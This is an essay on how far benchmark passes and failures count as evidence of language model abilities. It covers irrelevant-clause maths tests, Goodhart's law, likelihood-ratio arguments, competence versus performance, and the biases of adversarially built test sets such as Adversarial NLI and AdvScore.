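Suppose a model solves maths problems by recalling the steps of similar ones and turning every number into an operation. It will usually be right, because school problems rarely include irrelevant numbers. But if a problem about counting kiwis mentions how many of them are small, the model will wrongly subtract the small ones. This shortcut looks like a better explanation than understanding, because it accounts for the mistake as well as the right answers. Mirzadeh and colleagues accordingly suggest that the models reproduce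 reasoning steps from their training data.

This argument needs evidence that the passes and failures share a cause. A model might solve ordinary problems soundly and have a separate weakness, such as poor arithmetic with large numbers or a tendency to treat every detail in a question as relevant. A shared cause and a separate weakness would produce the same wrong answers, so collecting more of them won't show which explanation is right.

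Researchers have sometimes found evidence that a model's failures discredit its passes. *Line Goes Up?* (Fodor, 2025) describes an experiment in which Honghua Zhang and colleagues trained BERT on logical deduction puzzles. BERT was nearly perfect on new puzzles from the program that generated its training puzzles. It did much worse on puzzles from a slightly different program and was close to guessing on the harder ones, although people could see no overall difference between the two sets. Zhang and colleagues then identified statistical regularities in the training puzzles, showed that BERT was using them, and found that the second set lacked them. Here the failures discredit the passes because the researchers knew which shortcut produced the right answers and what happened without it.

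For the maths problems, the evidence is more mixed. Długosz and colleagues looked for causes in their eight models by changing the style of the worked examples. Microsoft's phi-2 no longer did worse on the new problems when it wrote a short program instead of doing the sums itself, which suggests that it had struggled with arithmetic. Google's gemma-2b did better on the new problems relative to the originals when the examples listed the known quantities under a separate heading, so it may have been losing track of which number belonged to what. Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral were the only models for which they found no explanation except patterns learned in training.

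Długosz and colleagues acknowledge that these diagnoses are guesses from behaviour. All the models they tested are also older and fairly small. But if two of the twenty models seem to rely on learned patterns, the general conclusion that language models don't reason needs better support than a drop in scores.

The irrelevant clauses make a stronger case, because the mistakes follow a pattern. Models tended to subtract whatever the clause mentioned, or to multiply when the problem included the word "discount". When a shopping problem gave today's prices and mentioned that prices were 10% lower last year, o1-preview took 10% off. In another experiment, Mirzadeh and colleagues first showed models eight solved versions of the same problem, without the irrelevant clause. Most models still did no better, although a few weaker ones improved a lot. Their difficulty evidently wasn't in finding the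 steps. These results could mean that the models habitually turn numbers into operations, or that they can do the maths but are bad at judging relevance.

### Failures that return in new forms

In August 2020 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the Winograd schemas, published a critique of GPT-3 based on about 150 prompts. When a newer version answered several of them correctly, the blogger Scott Alexander took this as a sign that such failures don't last. Marcus replied in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* that he and Davis had never been making a claim about particular prompts. They had sorted the failures into kinds: biological, physical, social and practical reasoning; tracking objects and people; and non sequiturs. Some of the examples now worked, but he saw no sign that anyone had solved any of these kinds of failure.

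In one repaired example, someone has dropped his clothes off at the dry cleaner's and not yet collected them, and the question is where they are. The newer model answered correctly, but it still advised a lawyer with stained trousers to wear his bathing suit to court. Davis also tried adding "Let's think step by step" to the question, a popular trick for improving GPT-3's answers. He asked when a cow that died yesterday would be alive again, and GPT-3 wrote that a new cow would have to be born and answered nine months.

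Marcus argues that these systems fail because they have no model of the world. More text gives them longer word sequences to match, which fixes some answers but doesn't give them that model. Developers may also have added the published examples to the training data, though nobody outside the company could check. Before GPT-4 was released, Marcus predicted that he and Davis, given free access to it, would find plenty of the same kinds of failures within a day. If he is right, scores on a test made of the old examples will keep improving while the underlying problem remains.

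The argument is right that a system can start answering one example correctly without gaining the ability the example was meant to test. But a category of error as broad as mistakes in physical reasoning persists as long as one such mistake remains, and a determined critic could keep finding them until the system was perfect. Showing that a category has persisted in a meaningful sense would require defining it in advance, writing new items without consulting the model, and comparing the failure rates of successive systems. Marcus allows that any given example had become more likely to be answered correctly, at least between GPT-2 and GPT-3, and that GPT-4 might make fewer glaring errors per attempt. He denies only that this is a qualitative change, and a falling failure rate can't settle that.

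Narrower kinds of failure, such as distraction by irrelevant text, can largely disappear. Retraining had hardly helped BiDAF once the distracting sentences were moved, but o4-mini ignored nearly all of Golsefid's sentences, which varied in content and number. However, o4-mini also calculated answers from impossible premises. This supports Marcus's argument, since a system with a good model of the world would probably not miss so often that the premises were impossible.

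### When the test becomes a target

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as the claim that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Fodor, a researcher at the University of Melbourne, applies it to language models. A record score brings publications, citations and press coverage, so developers choose designs, training data and settings that raise scores on the well-known benchmarks. Scores can then rise without a matching improvement on other tasks, even if developers have kept the test items out of the training data. He compares this with coaching for IQ tests, which raises people's scores but makes those scores worse at predicting performance on other tasks. He expects the effect to be larger for language models, because developers can adapt a model to a test much more thoroughly than a tutor can prepare a person.

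Fodor also doubts that most benchmarks ever measured anything useful. Their designers seldom explain why they chose the tasks or show that high scorers do better at real work. They tend to assume that a task that requires intelligence in people also requires it in machines, although chess programs showed otherwise. FrontierMath, which introduced a set of very hard maths problems, states that solving them demands deep understanding. Fodor replies that this may be true for people but is an open question for machines, especially as the test checks only the final answer.

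Fodor's most interesting example is GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Human experts scored about twice as well as non-experts on the easier questions and four times as well on the hardest, but language models scored about the same on both. Fodor infers that the models answered differently from people and may have relied on superficial cues. The first inference is reasonable, but the second doesn't follow, since a calculator is also as accurate on long multiplications as on short ones without relying on such cues.

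Goodhart's law is a reason to expect a weaker link between score and ability, but not a reason to expect no link. How much of the link remains varies by test and has to be measured, and developers may never have targeted an obscure or new benchmark. The law also applies to whatever replaces a benchmark. Adversarial test sets become targets as soon as developers train on them, as BiDAF's retraining illustrates. The argument therefore supports replacing tests often and keeping some of them secret.

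In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue, more radically, that general intelligence in machines is impossible and that benchmarks could not show otherwise. Their argument relies on ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Their example of a non-ergodic process, borrowed from the physicist Ole Peters, is a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. Averaged over many players, wealth grows by 5% a round, since (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a single player's long-run growth factor is √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.95, so almost everyone loses about 5% a round.

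Landgrebe and Smith think that human behaviour and its surroundings are so non-ergodic that the future doesn't resemble any sample of the past. Training reduces a model's average error on past examples, but that average, like a benchmark score, is a good guide only to further examples from the same source. They conclude that a high score cannot show how a system will perform when conditions change.

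A score can be evidence about performance under changed conditions, even though it guarantees nothing. A driving test samples a few roads on one afternoon, and people who pass it drive better in the snow than people who can't drive. If the argument ruled out learning anything from a fixed sample, it would also rule out learning anything from a fixed set of failures. Landgrebe and Smith are careful on this last point, saying that a benchmark's flaws show only that the test cannot establish that the ability is present, not that the ability is absent. They also acknowledge that models keep improving, though more modestly, on tests designed to keep answers out of the training data. This improvement fits poorly with their prediction that machines will fail such tests when developers can't prepare for them.

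### What Fodor would use instead

Fodor prefers evidence from adversarial stimuli and from interpretability research, which examines how a system arrives at its answers. Understanding and a good shortcut usually lead to the same answer on ordinary items, but they can lead to different answers on an adversarial one. In one study he cites, GPT-4 was right almost every time on some versions of a task about false beliefs and never right on two others. He likens such items to the puzzles that psychologists use to study biases in human judgement. The comparison doesn't fully support his case, because those psychologists found that people make systematic mistakes but did not conclude that people can't reason.

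His complaint about relevance also applies to adversarial items, since he gives no evidence that systems that fail them do worse at real work. Bowman and Dahl's objection that such tests guarantee poor results from current models applies too.

Evidence about how a system gets its right answers is more useful, because it bears directly on whether a high score shows ability. After one group of researchers reported that language models predicted the results of neuroscience studies better than experts did, another group trained models on neuroscience articles with the characters in reverse order. These models did the task slightly better than models trained on normal text, so a system can succeed at it without reading as people do. Other researchers inserted a mistake near the start of a model's written reasoning. On seven of eight tasks, the model still gave the same final answer more than 60%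 of the time. Much of its written reasoning therefore had little to do with how it reached the answer.

In February 2025 Fodor saw no reason to think that reasoning models would be different. As he understood them, they generate many candidate solutions and pick one using patterns learned from training, so they would still lack reasoning that holds up when irrelevant details change. Golsefid's results on school maths count against this view. Rewording, spelling mistakes, layout changes and irrelevant sentences had almost no effect on o4-mini. It did worse, at 0.87, when added instructions conflicted with the task. Fodor could answer that its developers had trained it on the kinds of alteration critics had already published. Testing that reply would require alterations no developer had seen, and human scores on the same items.

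## The case for keeping it as evidence

Passing a test can be evidence that a system has an ability without proving it. Critics of weak benchmarks often show that a system could have passed without the ability. This means that passing isn't proof, but it doesn't settle how much passing should count as evidence.

### What a pass is worth

A result supports a hypothesis if it is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second. *Likelihood ratio*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, illustrates it with a murder by knife. If Professor Plum would have used a knife 25% of the time and Mrs White only 5%, the knife favours Plum over White by 5 to 1. That is not enough to convict Plum, but a detective should still take it into account.

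For a benchmark, the ratio is

likelihood ratio = P(pass | able) / P(pass | not able)

where P(pass | able) is the probability of a pass if the system has the ability. Multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds after a pass.

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that a system has a 20% chance of being able before anyone tests it. An able system would pass with probability 0.95, and a system without the ability would pass with probability 0.3, through luck or shortcuts. The ratio is 0.95/0.3, or about 3.2, and

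P(able | pass) = (0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 0.44

The benchmark is weak, since nearly a third of systems without the ability pass it. A system that passes probably still lacks the ability, but passing more than doubles the chance that the ability is there.

Now suppose that systems have learned a shortcut, so that those without the ability pass with probability 0.9. By the same calculation, a pass raises the chance that a system has the ability only from 20% to 21%, which makes it almost worthless as evidence. This is the critics' strongest case, but it depends on the shortcut working that often. If the shortcut had raised the probability of passing without the ability only from 0.3 to 0.5, a pass would still have raised the chance from 20% to 32%. How much a shortcut improves a system's odds of passing therefore matters more than whether somebody has found one.

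Failing a weak benchmark can also be evidence that a system lacks the ability. In the original example, an able system fails with probability 0.05 and a system without the ability fails with probability 0.7, so a failure lowers the chance that the system is able from 20% to under 2%. With the shortcut, a failure still lowers it from 20% to 11%, even though a pass is now very weak evidence of ability.

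Several weak tests can add up to strong evidence. Passing two tests like the original one would raise the chance that a system has the ability to 71%, if a system without it is no more likely to pass the second test after passing the first. If the same shortcut works on both, the second pass adds much less evidence. Samuel Bowman, co-author of the 2021 critique of adversarial test sets, describes a case like this in an interview with Potts (2023), *Podcast episode*. He helped build SNLI, whose half a million items were nearly all about everyday scenes such as dogs on a beach. A model could do well by learning that a sentence about a dog and a frisbee probably implies one that mentions being outdoors.

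Bowman and his colleagues built a successor, MultiNLI, from ten kinds of text, including news and phone calls, with large amounts of training data from only five of them. To his surprise, systems did about as well on the other five. The systems could have learned English, or, as Bowman suspects, they could have learned heuristics that worked on every kind of text. Either would produce the same result, so the extra tests hardly favoured one explanation over the other.

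People can agree about a likelihood ratio even if they disagree about the prior. With a ratio of 3.2, a sceptic who starts at 1% ends at about 3%, and an enthusiast who starts at 60% ends at about 83%. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic*, a view called likelihoodism holds that statisticians should concern themselves only with how evidence favours one hypothesis over another. The dispute about benchmarks is harder to settle because people also disagree about how probable a pass is without the ability. Each person can still apply Bayes' rule to their own estimate, but they will disagree about how strongly a pass counts as evidence. Experiments can narrow this disagreement, for example by measuring how well a system does when the information needed to answer is removed.

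### What a found failure is worth

The same arithmetic applies to failures. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an able system gets one item in 1,000 wrong and an unable one gets one in 20 wrong. If a tester draws items at random, the probability that a system with error rate e fails at least once in n tries is

P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − e)^n

| Number of tries | Able system fails at least once | Unable system fails at least once | Ratio in favour of "unable" |
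|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 5% | 50 to 1 |
| 20 | 2% | 64% | 32 to 1 |
| 100 | 10% | 99% | 10 to 1 |
| 1,000 | 63% | almost 100% | 1.6 to 1 |

A failure found within 20 tries is strong evidence that the system lacks the ability being tested, but a failure that takes 1,000 tries to find is hardly evidence at all. Testers have to report the number of tries so that readers can tell these cases apart.

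They should also report how many failures they found. With these error rates, exactly one failure in 20 tries favours "unable" by 19 to 1. One failure in about 79 tries favours neither, and one in 1,000 favours "able" by more than 10^20 to 1, because an unable system would have failed about fifty times. A critic who publishes the only mistake he found in many tries may therefore have collected strong evidence that the system is able.

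A real system could have any error rate. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) proposes estimating the rate and reporting a credible interval, the range that probably contains it. If every error rate is equally plausible at the outset, one failure in 20 tries gives an estimate of 9%, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 24%. One failure in 1,000 gives 0.2%, with an interval from about 0.02% to 0.56%. The paper offers its method as a replacement for Pass@k, a score that counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. Pass@k can mislead in the opposite direction from adversarial testing, since a system given enough attempts may solve a problem by luck.

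People who hunt for failures don't draw questions at random, and their skill can make a failure weaker or stronger evidence that a system is unable. Suppose a tester writes questions that are hard for any system. They fool an able system one time in 50 and an unable one half the time, so a failure within 20 tries favours "unable" by only 3 to 1. Each of his questions is about twenty times as likely as a random one to make an able system fail. Suppose instead that he has identified a shortcut and writes questions that break it. An able system still fails only one in 1,000 of them, while a system that relies on the shortcut fails half. A failure within 20 tries then favours "unable" by about 50 to 1.

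Running the same search against people helps show what kind of skill the systems are using. Nearly all of the systems' wrong answers came from Jia and Liang's distracting sentences, compared with only about a quarter of people's, which suggests that the sentences mainly mislead systems that match words.

How much a failure counts also depends on the claim being tested. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of BERT, which does well on some natural language inference datasets and fails on others. These failures matter much more if the tests are meant to show that BERT understands language in general.

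### Competence and performance

The calculations so far treat an able system's mistakes as rare accidents, but it may make the same mistake repeatedly for reasons other than a lack of ability. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, what a system knows, from performance, what it does on a given occasion. Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction in 1965, and Firestone (2020) argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that researchers should apply it to machines. A native English speaker may say "I swimmed yesterday" although he knows the correct form. He may also get lost in a sentence with several nested clauses because he runs out of working memory. But if he can't understand Mandarin, he lacks the knowledge.

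Psychologists tell these cases apart by removing the suspected obstacle. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall. But when they watch puppet shows in which some objects rest on a surface and others float, they look longer at the floating ones, so their clumsiness had hidden what they knew. Chimpanzees that grow up around English speakers don't learn to speak, perhaps only because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, who lived with a human family. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which made it more likely that chimpanzees lack the ability.

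Firestone applies the same method to image classifiers. One classifier, which had to choose from a fixed list of labels, labelled a pattern of bars and swirls as a crossword puzzle. The choice looks less absurd given that constraint. When Firestone and a colleague gave people a similar choice, participants picked the machine's label more often than chance would predict. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* later re-analysed these results using a different statistical approach, although its peer reviewers noted that some agreement above chance remained.

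He also describes a failure he thinks is real. Nine image classifiers performed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes in a simple picture were the same. People learned one such problem from six examples, while the best classifier had not learned it after a million. Ducklings can do similar tasks. A restrictive list of labels can't explain the failure, because there were only two possible answers.

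A language model may do badly on a test because of how researchers ask the question. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe an experiment on grammar by Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank, who asked models which of two sentences was better English, "every child has studied" or "every child have studied". They also measured directly which sentence each model assigned a higher probability. The direct measurements often gave better results, apparently because a model can track grammar without being good at answering questions about it. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) suggests treating these probabilities as evidence of a model's competence and its answers to prompts as its performance. Researchers can do this only if the developer gives them access to the probabilities.

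Unequal conditions can also make people look better than machines. In one study, people did better than language models on nested sentences, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen gave models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

Sometimes a model needs more computation to answer correctly. Millière and Rathkopf give the example of a WinoGrande sentence in which somebody tries to make lamps by putting glow sticks in jars, but has to get larger jars because something was too big. An experimental model called Huginn favoured "jars" after a few internal steps and the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more. With only two options, a single switch to the right answer could be luck. But Huginn's scores on reasoning benchmarks also rose with more steps, which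 is less likely to be luck.

The distinction could be used to excuse every failure. Millière and Rathkopf discuss a dispute about puzzles in which a model must continue a pattern of letters. Models did well with the normal alphabet and worse with a scrambled one, which critics took as a sign that the models couldn't reason by analogy. Defenders replied that the scrambled version also requires counting, which language models do badly without tools. This reply is useful only because people can test it, for example by giving a model a program that counts. If the model still fails, trouble with counting doesn't explain the failure.

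*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) applies a similar check to ordering problems. These can grow without requiring any new kind of reasoning, so a system able to solve small ones is in principle able to solve large ones. Letting models write out their reasoning and training them further both helped, but substantial failures remained. These failures are better evidence of a missing ability than a single failure on the first attempt, but they aren't conclusive. Larger problems also put more strain on memory, and even people who understand nested sentences get lost when the nesting gets deep enough.

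### Trick questions for people

People readily answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, even though they know the ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion, and they don't conclude from it that people can't understand questions. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) reports that early or small language models often made the same mistake.

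When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", even though they know the ark was Noah's. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this mistake with one that some models make on a riddle. In the riddle, a father dies in a car crash and the surgeon refuses to operate on the injured boy because "that boy is my son". The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some models gave this answer even when the riddle had been changed so that the mother died. Critics saw this as pure regurgitation. Grzankowski and colleagues think that the familiar wording triggered a learned answer too quickly, much as the mention of the ark does for people. They acknowledge that people may be less vulnerable to this particular riddle.

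They accept that failures can count against an ability. If a student does well on one teacher's arithmetic tests and no better than chance on everyone else's, he has probably memorised the answers. But they reject the inference from an isolated failure when another explanation is just as good. Language models' trouble counting the r's in "strawberry" is an example. A model receives the word in chunks, perhaps "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than as individual letters, so the mistake is closer to a failure of perception than of reasoning.

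*Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing's 1950 paper, discusses questions designed to defeat a machine. Mathematical logic shows that any computer that answers yes-or-no questions must answer some wrongly or never answer them. One can construct such a question by asking the computer about a machine closely related to itself. Some people took this as proof that machines have a limitation that human minds don't. Turing replied that nobody had shown human minds to be free of it. He added that we give too many wrong answers ourselves to take much pleasure in a machine's mistake, and that the questioner has scored only a "petty triumph" over one machine, since another might answer the same question correctly.

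Turing's reply works well against someone who declares machines inferior because of one failure. It doesn't defend a system that gets a third of ordinary questions wrong, because he was arguing about whether machines must sometimes fail, not how often they do.

### Whether machine errors are different in kind

An obvious objection is that people's mistakes are nothing like those of machines. Somebody who falls for the Moses question sees the mistake as soon as it is pointed out. Firestone's examples of machine errors include an image classifier that took an overturned school bus for a snowplough, and a system that could solve college-level maths problems but not 1+1+1+1+1+1+1. Such errors suggest that these systems reach even their right answers differently from people. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) likewise says that a failure to generalise beyond the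 surface form of a question may indicate that a model works differently from people, but it warns against relying on single examples.

Part of the reply is that critics compare machines with an idealised person. The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls this bias "anthropofabulation", and *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* argues that it threatens the validity of comparisons between machines and people. Firestone adds that we tend to compare a machine in bad conditions with an imagined skilled person in good ones. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) asks why researchers should dismiss people's grammatical slips as performance errors but count every slip by a model against its competence. If a person can know grammar without near-perfect accuracy, the same standard should apply to a model.

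Millière and Rathkopf respond to the point about strange errors by arguing that an unfamiliar method can still be sound. If a model learned a way of adding that no person uses, and it worked for any numbers, the model could add. A huge table of memorised sums wouldn't give it the same ability, because the table would be useless for any sum not in it. The important question is therefore how widely the method works, which a strange mistake doesn't answer.

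Grzankowski and colleagues add that anyone who thinks a strange mistake disqualifies a system has to say which human traits are essential to the ability. For example, people usually feel some discomfort when evidence contradicts their beliefs, but it is far from clear that a system without this discomfort lacks beliefs. They concede that a catastrophic enough pattern of errors would be strong evidence that an ability is missing.

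The objection does count against using human experience to interpret a machine's score. Examiners know roughly what else a student who passes an exam can do, because they have seen many students. They can't assume that the same holds for a system that learns and fails differently. A person would find it very hard to pass a law exam by memorising a million old questions, but a machine might not. Researchers therefore have to test machines to find out how likely they are to pass without the ability. Until somebody has done that, a machine's pass may deserve less weight than a person's, even if the machine's errors don't show that it lacks the ability.

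### The harm in underclaiming

Underclaiming means describing systems as less able than the evidence shows. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, found several forms of it in research papers. Some papers cited Jia and Liang's 2017 results as if they applied to current systems. Others used items selected to defeat a model as evidence of what models in general can't do, although any model would score zero on a test made entirely of its own failures.

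Underclaiming can also happen when research lags behind new models. Bowman sampled ten papers from a 2021 conference that analysed pretrained language models. None studied a model released after summer 2019, and five studied only BERT. Newer models could be very different. On one version of the Winograd schemas, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while the newer DeBERTa got 96% right.

Bowman thinks that this does harm even when researchers mean well. A critic may emphasise a system's weaknesses, hoping to stop a company from using it to moderate posts or screen job applications. But if the company can see that the system is useful, it has little reason to believe the critic's claim that the system doesn't understand language. It may then ignore the same critic when he correctly says that the system is biased, which would harm the people the system treats unfairly.

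The other harm is that people will be unprepared for more capable systems. Bowman expects large effects on education, medicine and law, and on surveillance and misinformation, and he takes seriously the possibility of catastrophe. Governments and researchers can't prepare for these if they believe progress is an illusion. He argues that an accurate picture would also help if the fears of catastrophe turned out to be unfounded, since money and effort could then go elsewhere.

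The point about credibility is plausible, but Bowman supports it by reasoning about how companies would react, without citing cases in which they stopped listening. He also acknowledges that overclaiming does harm, for example by encouraging people to use unreliable systems where mistakes are dangerous. His argument is a reason to report failures carefully, but neither kind of harm is evidence about what a system can do.

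He suggests that anyone describing a failure should say what kind of model failed, whether it is much less capable than the best available models, and whether the test was designed to trick it or a similar model. Readers would also need to know the number of tries.

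## Whether adversarially built tests can replace weak benchmarks

If people can keep writing questions that a high-scoring system gets wrong, those questions could become the new test. Once a later system answers most of them correctly, people would write another set that it gets wrong. A high score on one fixed set of questions would then not be enough to claim that a task had been solved.

Nie and colleagues proposed an adversarially built test, Adversarial NLI, which they hoped would be a "moving post" instead of a fixed target. One reason was how quickly tests were becoming obsolete. Machines took around 15 years to get close to human accuracy on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and about seven to pass it on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. GLUE, a set of language tasks from 2018, was saturated within a year, meaning that the best systems scored too close together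 to distinguish.

The other reason was that models rely on shortcuts. Somebody testing a live model can find its shortcuts and write items that defeat it, and developers can train the next model on those items. BERT scored 0% on the first round's test items because people had chosen them to defeat it. Training on other items from that round raised its score to 44.2%, and adding the second round's items raised it to 57.3%. But the same training raised its score on the third round only from 28.8% to 33.4%, about what guessing would give, so it had mostly learned to handle the kinds of item it had been trained on.

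Kiela and colleagues had a more encouraging result with detecting hate speech. After four rounds of attack and retraining, their model scored 94% on HateCheck, a separate set of diagnostic items. They also argue that worst-case performance matters more than average performance when people depend on a system for something critical.

They anticipated several objections, including that scores from different rounds aren't comparable. They point out that researchers already accept this in the regular machine translation contests, which use new texts each time. Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) offered a more practical answer in *Dynaboard*. Developers upload their models to a shared platform instead of reporting their own scores, so the organisers can run old models on new tests.

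Progress might also be cyclical if models forget what they learned in earlier rounds while writers concentrate on a new weakness. Kiela and colleagues, who proposed these moving tests, therefore recommend also testing models on every past round and on any good fixed test, perhaps with more weight on recent rounds.

Adversarially built tests also cost more to make. A checked item cost about $1.00 for Adversarial NLI, compared with $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for MultiNLI. Kiela and colleagues think adversarial items may stay useful for longer.

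### A score of zero by construction

Bowman objects that a test made of a model's failures can't measure that model's ability. A model that gets one item in 1,000 wrong would score zero on a test made of its own mistakes, and so would a model that gets half of all items wrong.

Models similar to the adversary model will do badly too, because they make many of the same mistakes. If the adversary model gets a share e of all items wrong, and it and another model both get a share b wrong, then the other model's score on a test made of the adversary's mistakes is

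score = 1 − b/e

Suppose, with invented figures, that the adversary gets 2% of items wrong. A close relative also gets 2% wrong, and half of its mistakes are the same ones, so b is 1% and the relative scores 50%. An unrelated model gets 10% wrong, but its mistakes are independent of the adversary's, so b is 0.2% and it scores 90%. The test ranks the unrelated model far above the relative, though it makes five times as many mistakes on the whole task. In practice some items are hard for every model, so the unrelated model would score a little lower.

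In the second round of Adversarial NLI, people wrote examples to fool copies of RoBERTa, which scored 19.3% on that round. BERT, which had trained on less data, scored 28.9%, even though RoBERTa was better on both SNLI and MultiNLI. Both scores are below the 33% expected from guessing, so the comparison mainly shows which model's mistakes the writers had collected.

Bowman's argument also applies to people. Readers often disagree about an item because it calls for judgement, and the label is then whatever most of them chose. Even a perfectly careful reader will sometimes be in the minority, and would score zero on a test built only from the items where they disagreed with the majority. Bowman concludes that absolute scores on such tests are "meaningless as measures of model capabilities".

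### What human checks and several adversaries change

Nie and colleagues' human checks show that some people can pass the test, since the checkers did. But a careful reader who disagrees with the checkers can still be marked wrong.

Checking items after they are written can also fail to remove bias introduced during writing. In a 2022 keynote, *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*, Bowman warned that the usual interfaces make it easy to decide judgement calls against the model by accident. For example, a writer who sees the model choose one defensible answer has a reason to argue for the other.

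Even perfect checking of the failures wouldn't show how many attempts it took to find them. Nie and colleagues regard a falling share of attempts that fool the model as a sign of a better model, as long as the writers are equally skilled and the passages equally difficult. That share is a better measure of a model's reliability than its score on the failures.

Several adversary models can still share weaknesses. Nie and colleagues' copies of RoBERTa differed only in random choices during training and scored well below chance on the rounds written against them. Kiela and colleagues suggest combining models with many different designs. They admit that nobody can include models that don't exist yet, but hope a mixed group of good models will be close enough.

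If each item must defeat every model in a mixed group, all of those models start at or near zero, however able they are, so their absolute scores still don't measure their ability. Using a mixed group does make the test fairer to each member, since no single model is the only target.

Bowman's argument is much weaker against high scores. A new model could still correctly answer 95% of the items an older model failed. If it does, and it hasn't seen the answers, it has overcome most of the weaknesses those items exposed. Calling the scores "meaningless" is therefore right for the adversary model but too strong for a very different one. Even so, a high score doesn't show how the new model would do on ordinary items, because the test is a selection of hard ones.

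The keynote adds that a harder test isn't necessarily more representative. People choose the task, but which parts of it the test covers depends on the adversary model's mistakes. If that model handles negation well and numbers badly, many of the items will test numbers. And because the best models are sure to score low, the test will look demanding even if many of its items are poor.

### Eighteen adversaries, four datasets

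Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured how much the choice of adversary matters. They adapted AFLite, the algorithm that removes predictable items, so that it filtered test items without training on them, and ran it with 18 adversary models on four datasets. MultiNLI and SNLI test natural language inference, while Cosmos QA and SocialIQA test common sense with multiple-choice questions. They then tested all 18 models on each filtered set.

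Filtering with stronger adversaries produced harder tests. On the full MultiNLI set, most models scored between 80 and 90%. When the strongest model, a version of DeBERTa, acted as the adversary, none scored above 45% on the examples that remained. Scores fell less on the common-sense datasets, and most models stayed well above chance. Phang and colleagues suspect this is because the models found those tasks harder to begin with, so the filter had fewer easy items to remove.

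The rankings also changed with the adversary, the model used for filtering. On MultiNLI and SNLI, filtering with strong adversaries scrambled the order. On the common-sense datasets, better models still tended to rank higher, but their exact order depended on the adversary.

Phang and colleagues offer two possible readings of this. Filtered tests may be unreliable for comparing models, or a strong adversary may leave only items that are hard for every model, so that all of them score close to chance and their order is random. On the natural language inference sets, the scores ended up between about 35% and 45%. If a filtered set had 500 items, a score of 40% would have a standard error of about two points, so 18 models within ten points of one another would often change rank by chance.

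When a model took a test filtered by a model with the same starting point, it almost always fell in the ranking, usually by several places. The exceptions were models already too weak to fall further. No model rose, though random noise would have raised some, so luck can't explain everything. This is the bias Bowman describes against models related to the adversary.

The filter also favoured disputed items. Five people had labelled each MultiNLI and SNLI test item, and the stronger the adversary, the less they had agreed on the items that remained. Those items may have been difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled, and the study can't separate these explanations. In any case, the comparison between models came to depend on the items whose official answers were least certain. Combining several adversaries might make the rankings more stable, but Phang and colleagues don't expect it to remove the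 bias towards disputed items, since every adversary they tried produced it. They suggest collecting more opinions on these items and having models predict how people's answers divide, instead of marking one answer as right.

AFLite is an automatic filter, so these results don't transfer directly to tests that people write. Phang and colleagues found a milder version of the same pattern on two such tests, Adversarial NLI and AdversarialQA. Both were harder for every model, stronger models still did relatively better, and the adversary's scores tended to drop most. On the second and third rounds of Adversarial NLI, most models scored at chance, the largest DeBERTa models did better, and RoBERTa scored well below chance. Only two of the 18 models had been used as adversaries by the human writers, so Phang and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about human-written tests.

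Their models were also small by current standards, with between 45 million and 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and did not include text-generating models such as GPT-3. The size of the effect could be quite different for current systems, but a test built from one model's mistakes is still biased against models that share them.

### Requiring people to succeed

A test can be called adversarial long after models have learned to pass it, or when people can't pass it either. *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (Sung, Gor and colleagues, 2024) introduces a measure called AdvScore to detect both problems. AdvScore gives an item a positive score only if skilled people are more likely than skilled models to get it right.

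The calculation uses item response theory, a method from educational testing. It assumes that the probability of a right answer depends on the test-taker's skill β, the item's difficulty θ and its discrimination γ, which is how sharply the item separates stronger test-takers from weaker ones:

P(right answer) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(β − θ)))

If skill equals difficulty, the probability is one half. A program estimates all three quantities from the answers that people and models gave. AdvScore then takes the people with above-average skill and the models with above-average skill, finds the average skill in each group, and calculates each group's probability of success. The margin μ is the people's probability minus the models'. The score for an item is

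AdvScore = μ / (1 + δ) × (1 + κ)

where δ measures how far the most skilled people differ in their chances of answering correctly, which may be a sign that the item is ambiguous. The bonus κ rewards items that separate strong test-takers from weak ones. Sung and colleagues calculate it from the area under a curve, but with this formula it reduces to 1 − e^(−γ), so it lies between 0 and 1 if stronger test-takers do better on the item. A dataset's AdvScore is the average over its items.

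They compared four adversarial datasets, using ten models, the strongest of which included GPT-4 and a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3:

| Dataset | Margin (μ) | Disagreement (δ) | Discrimination bonus (κ) | AdvScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvQA | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| TrickMe | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| FM2 | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.22 | −0.07 |
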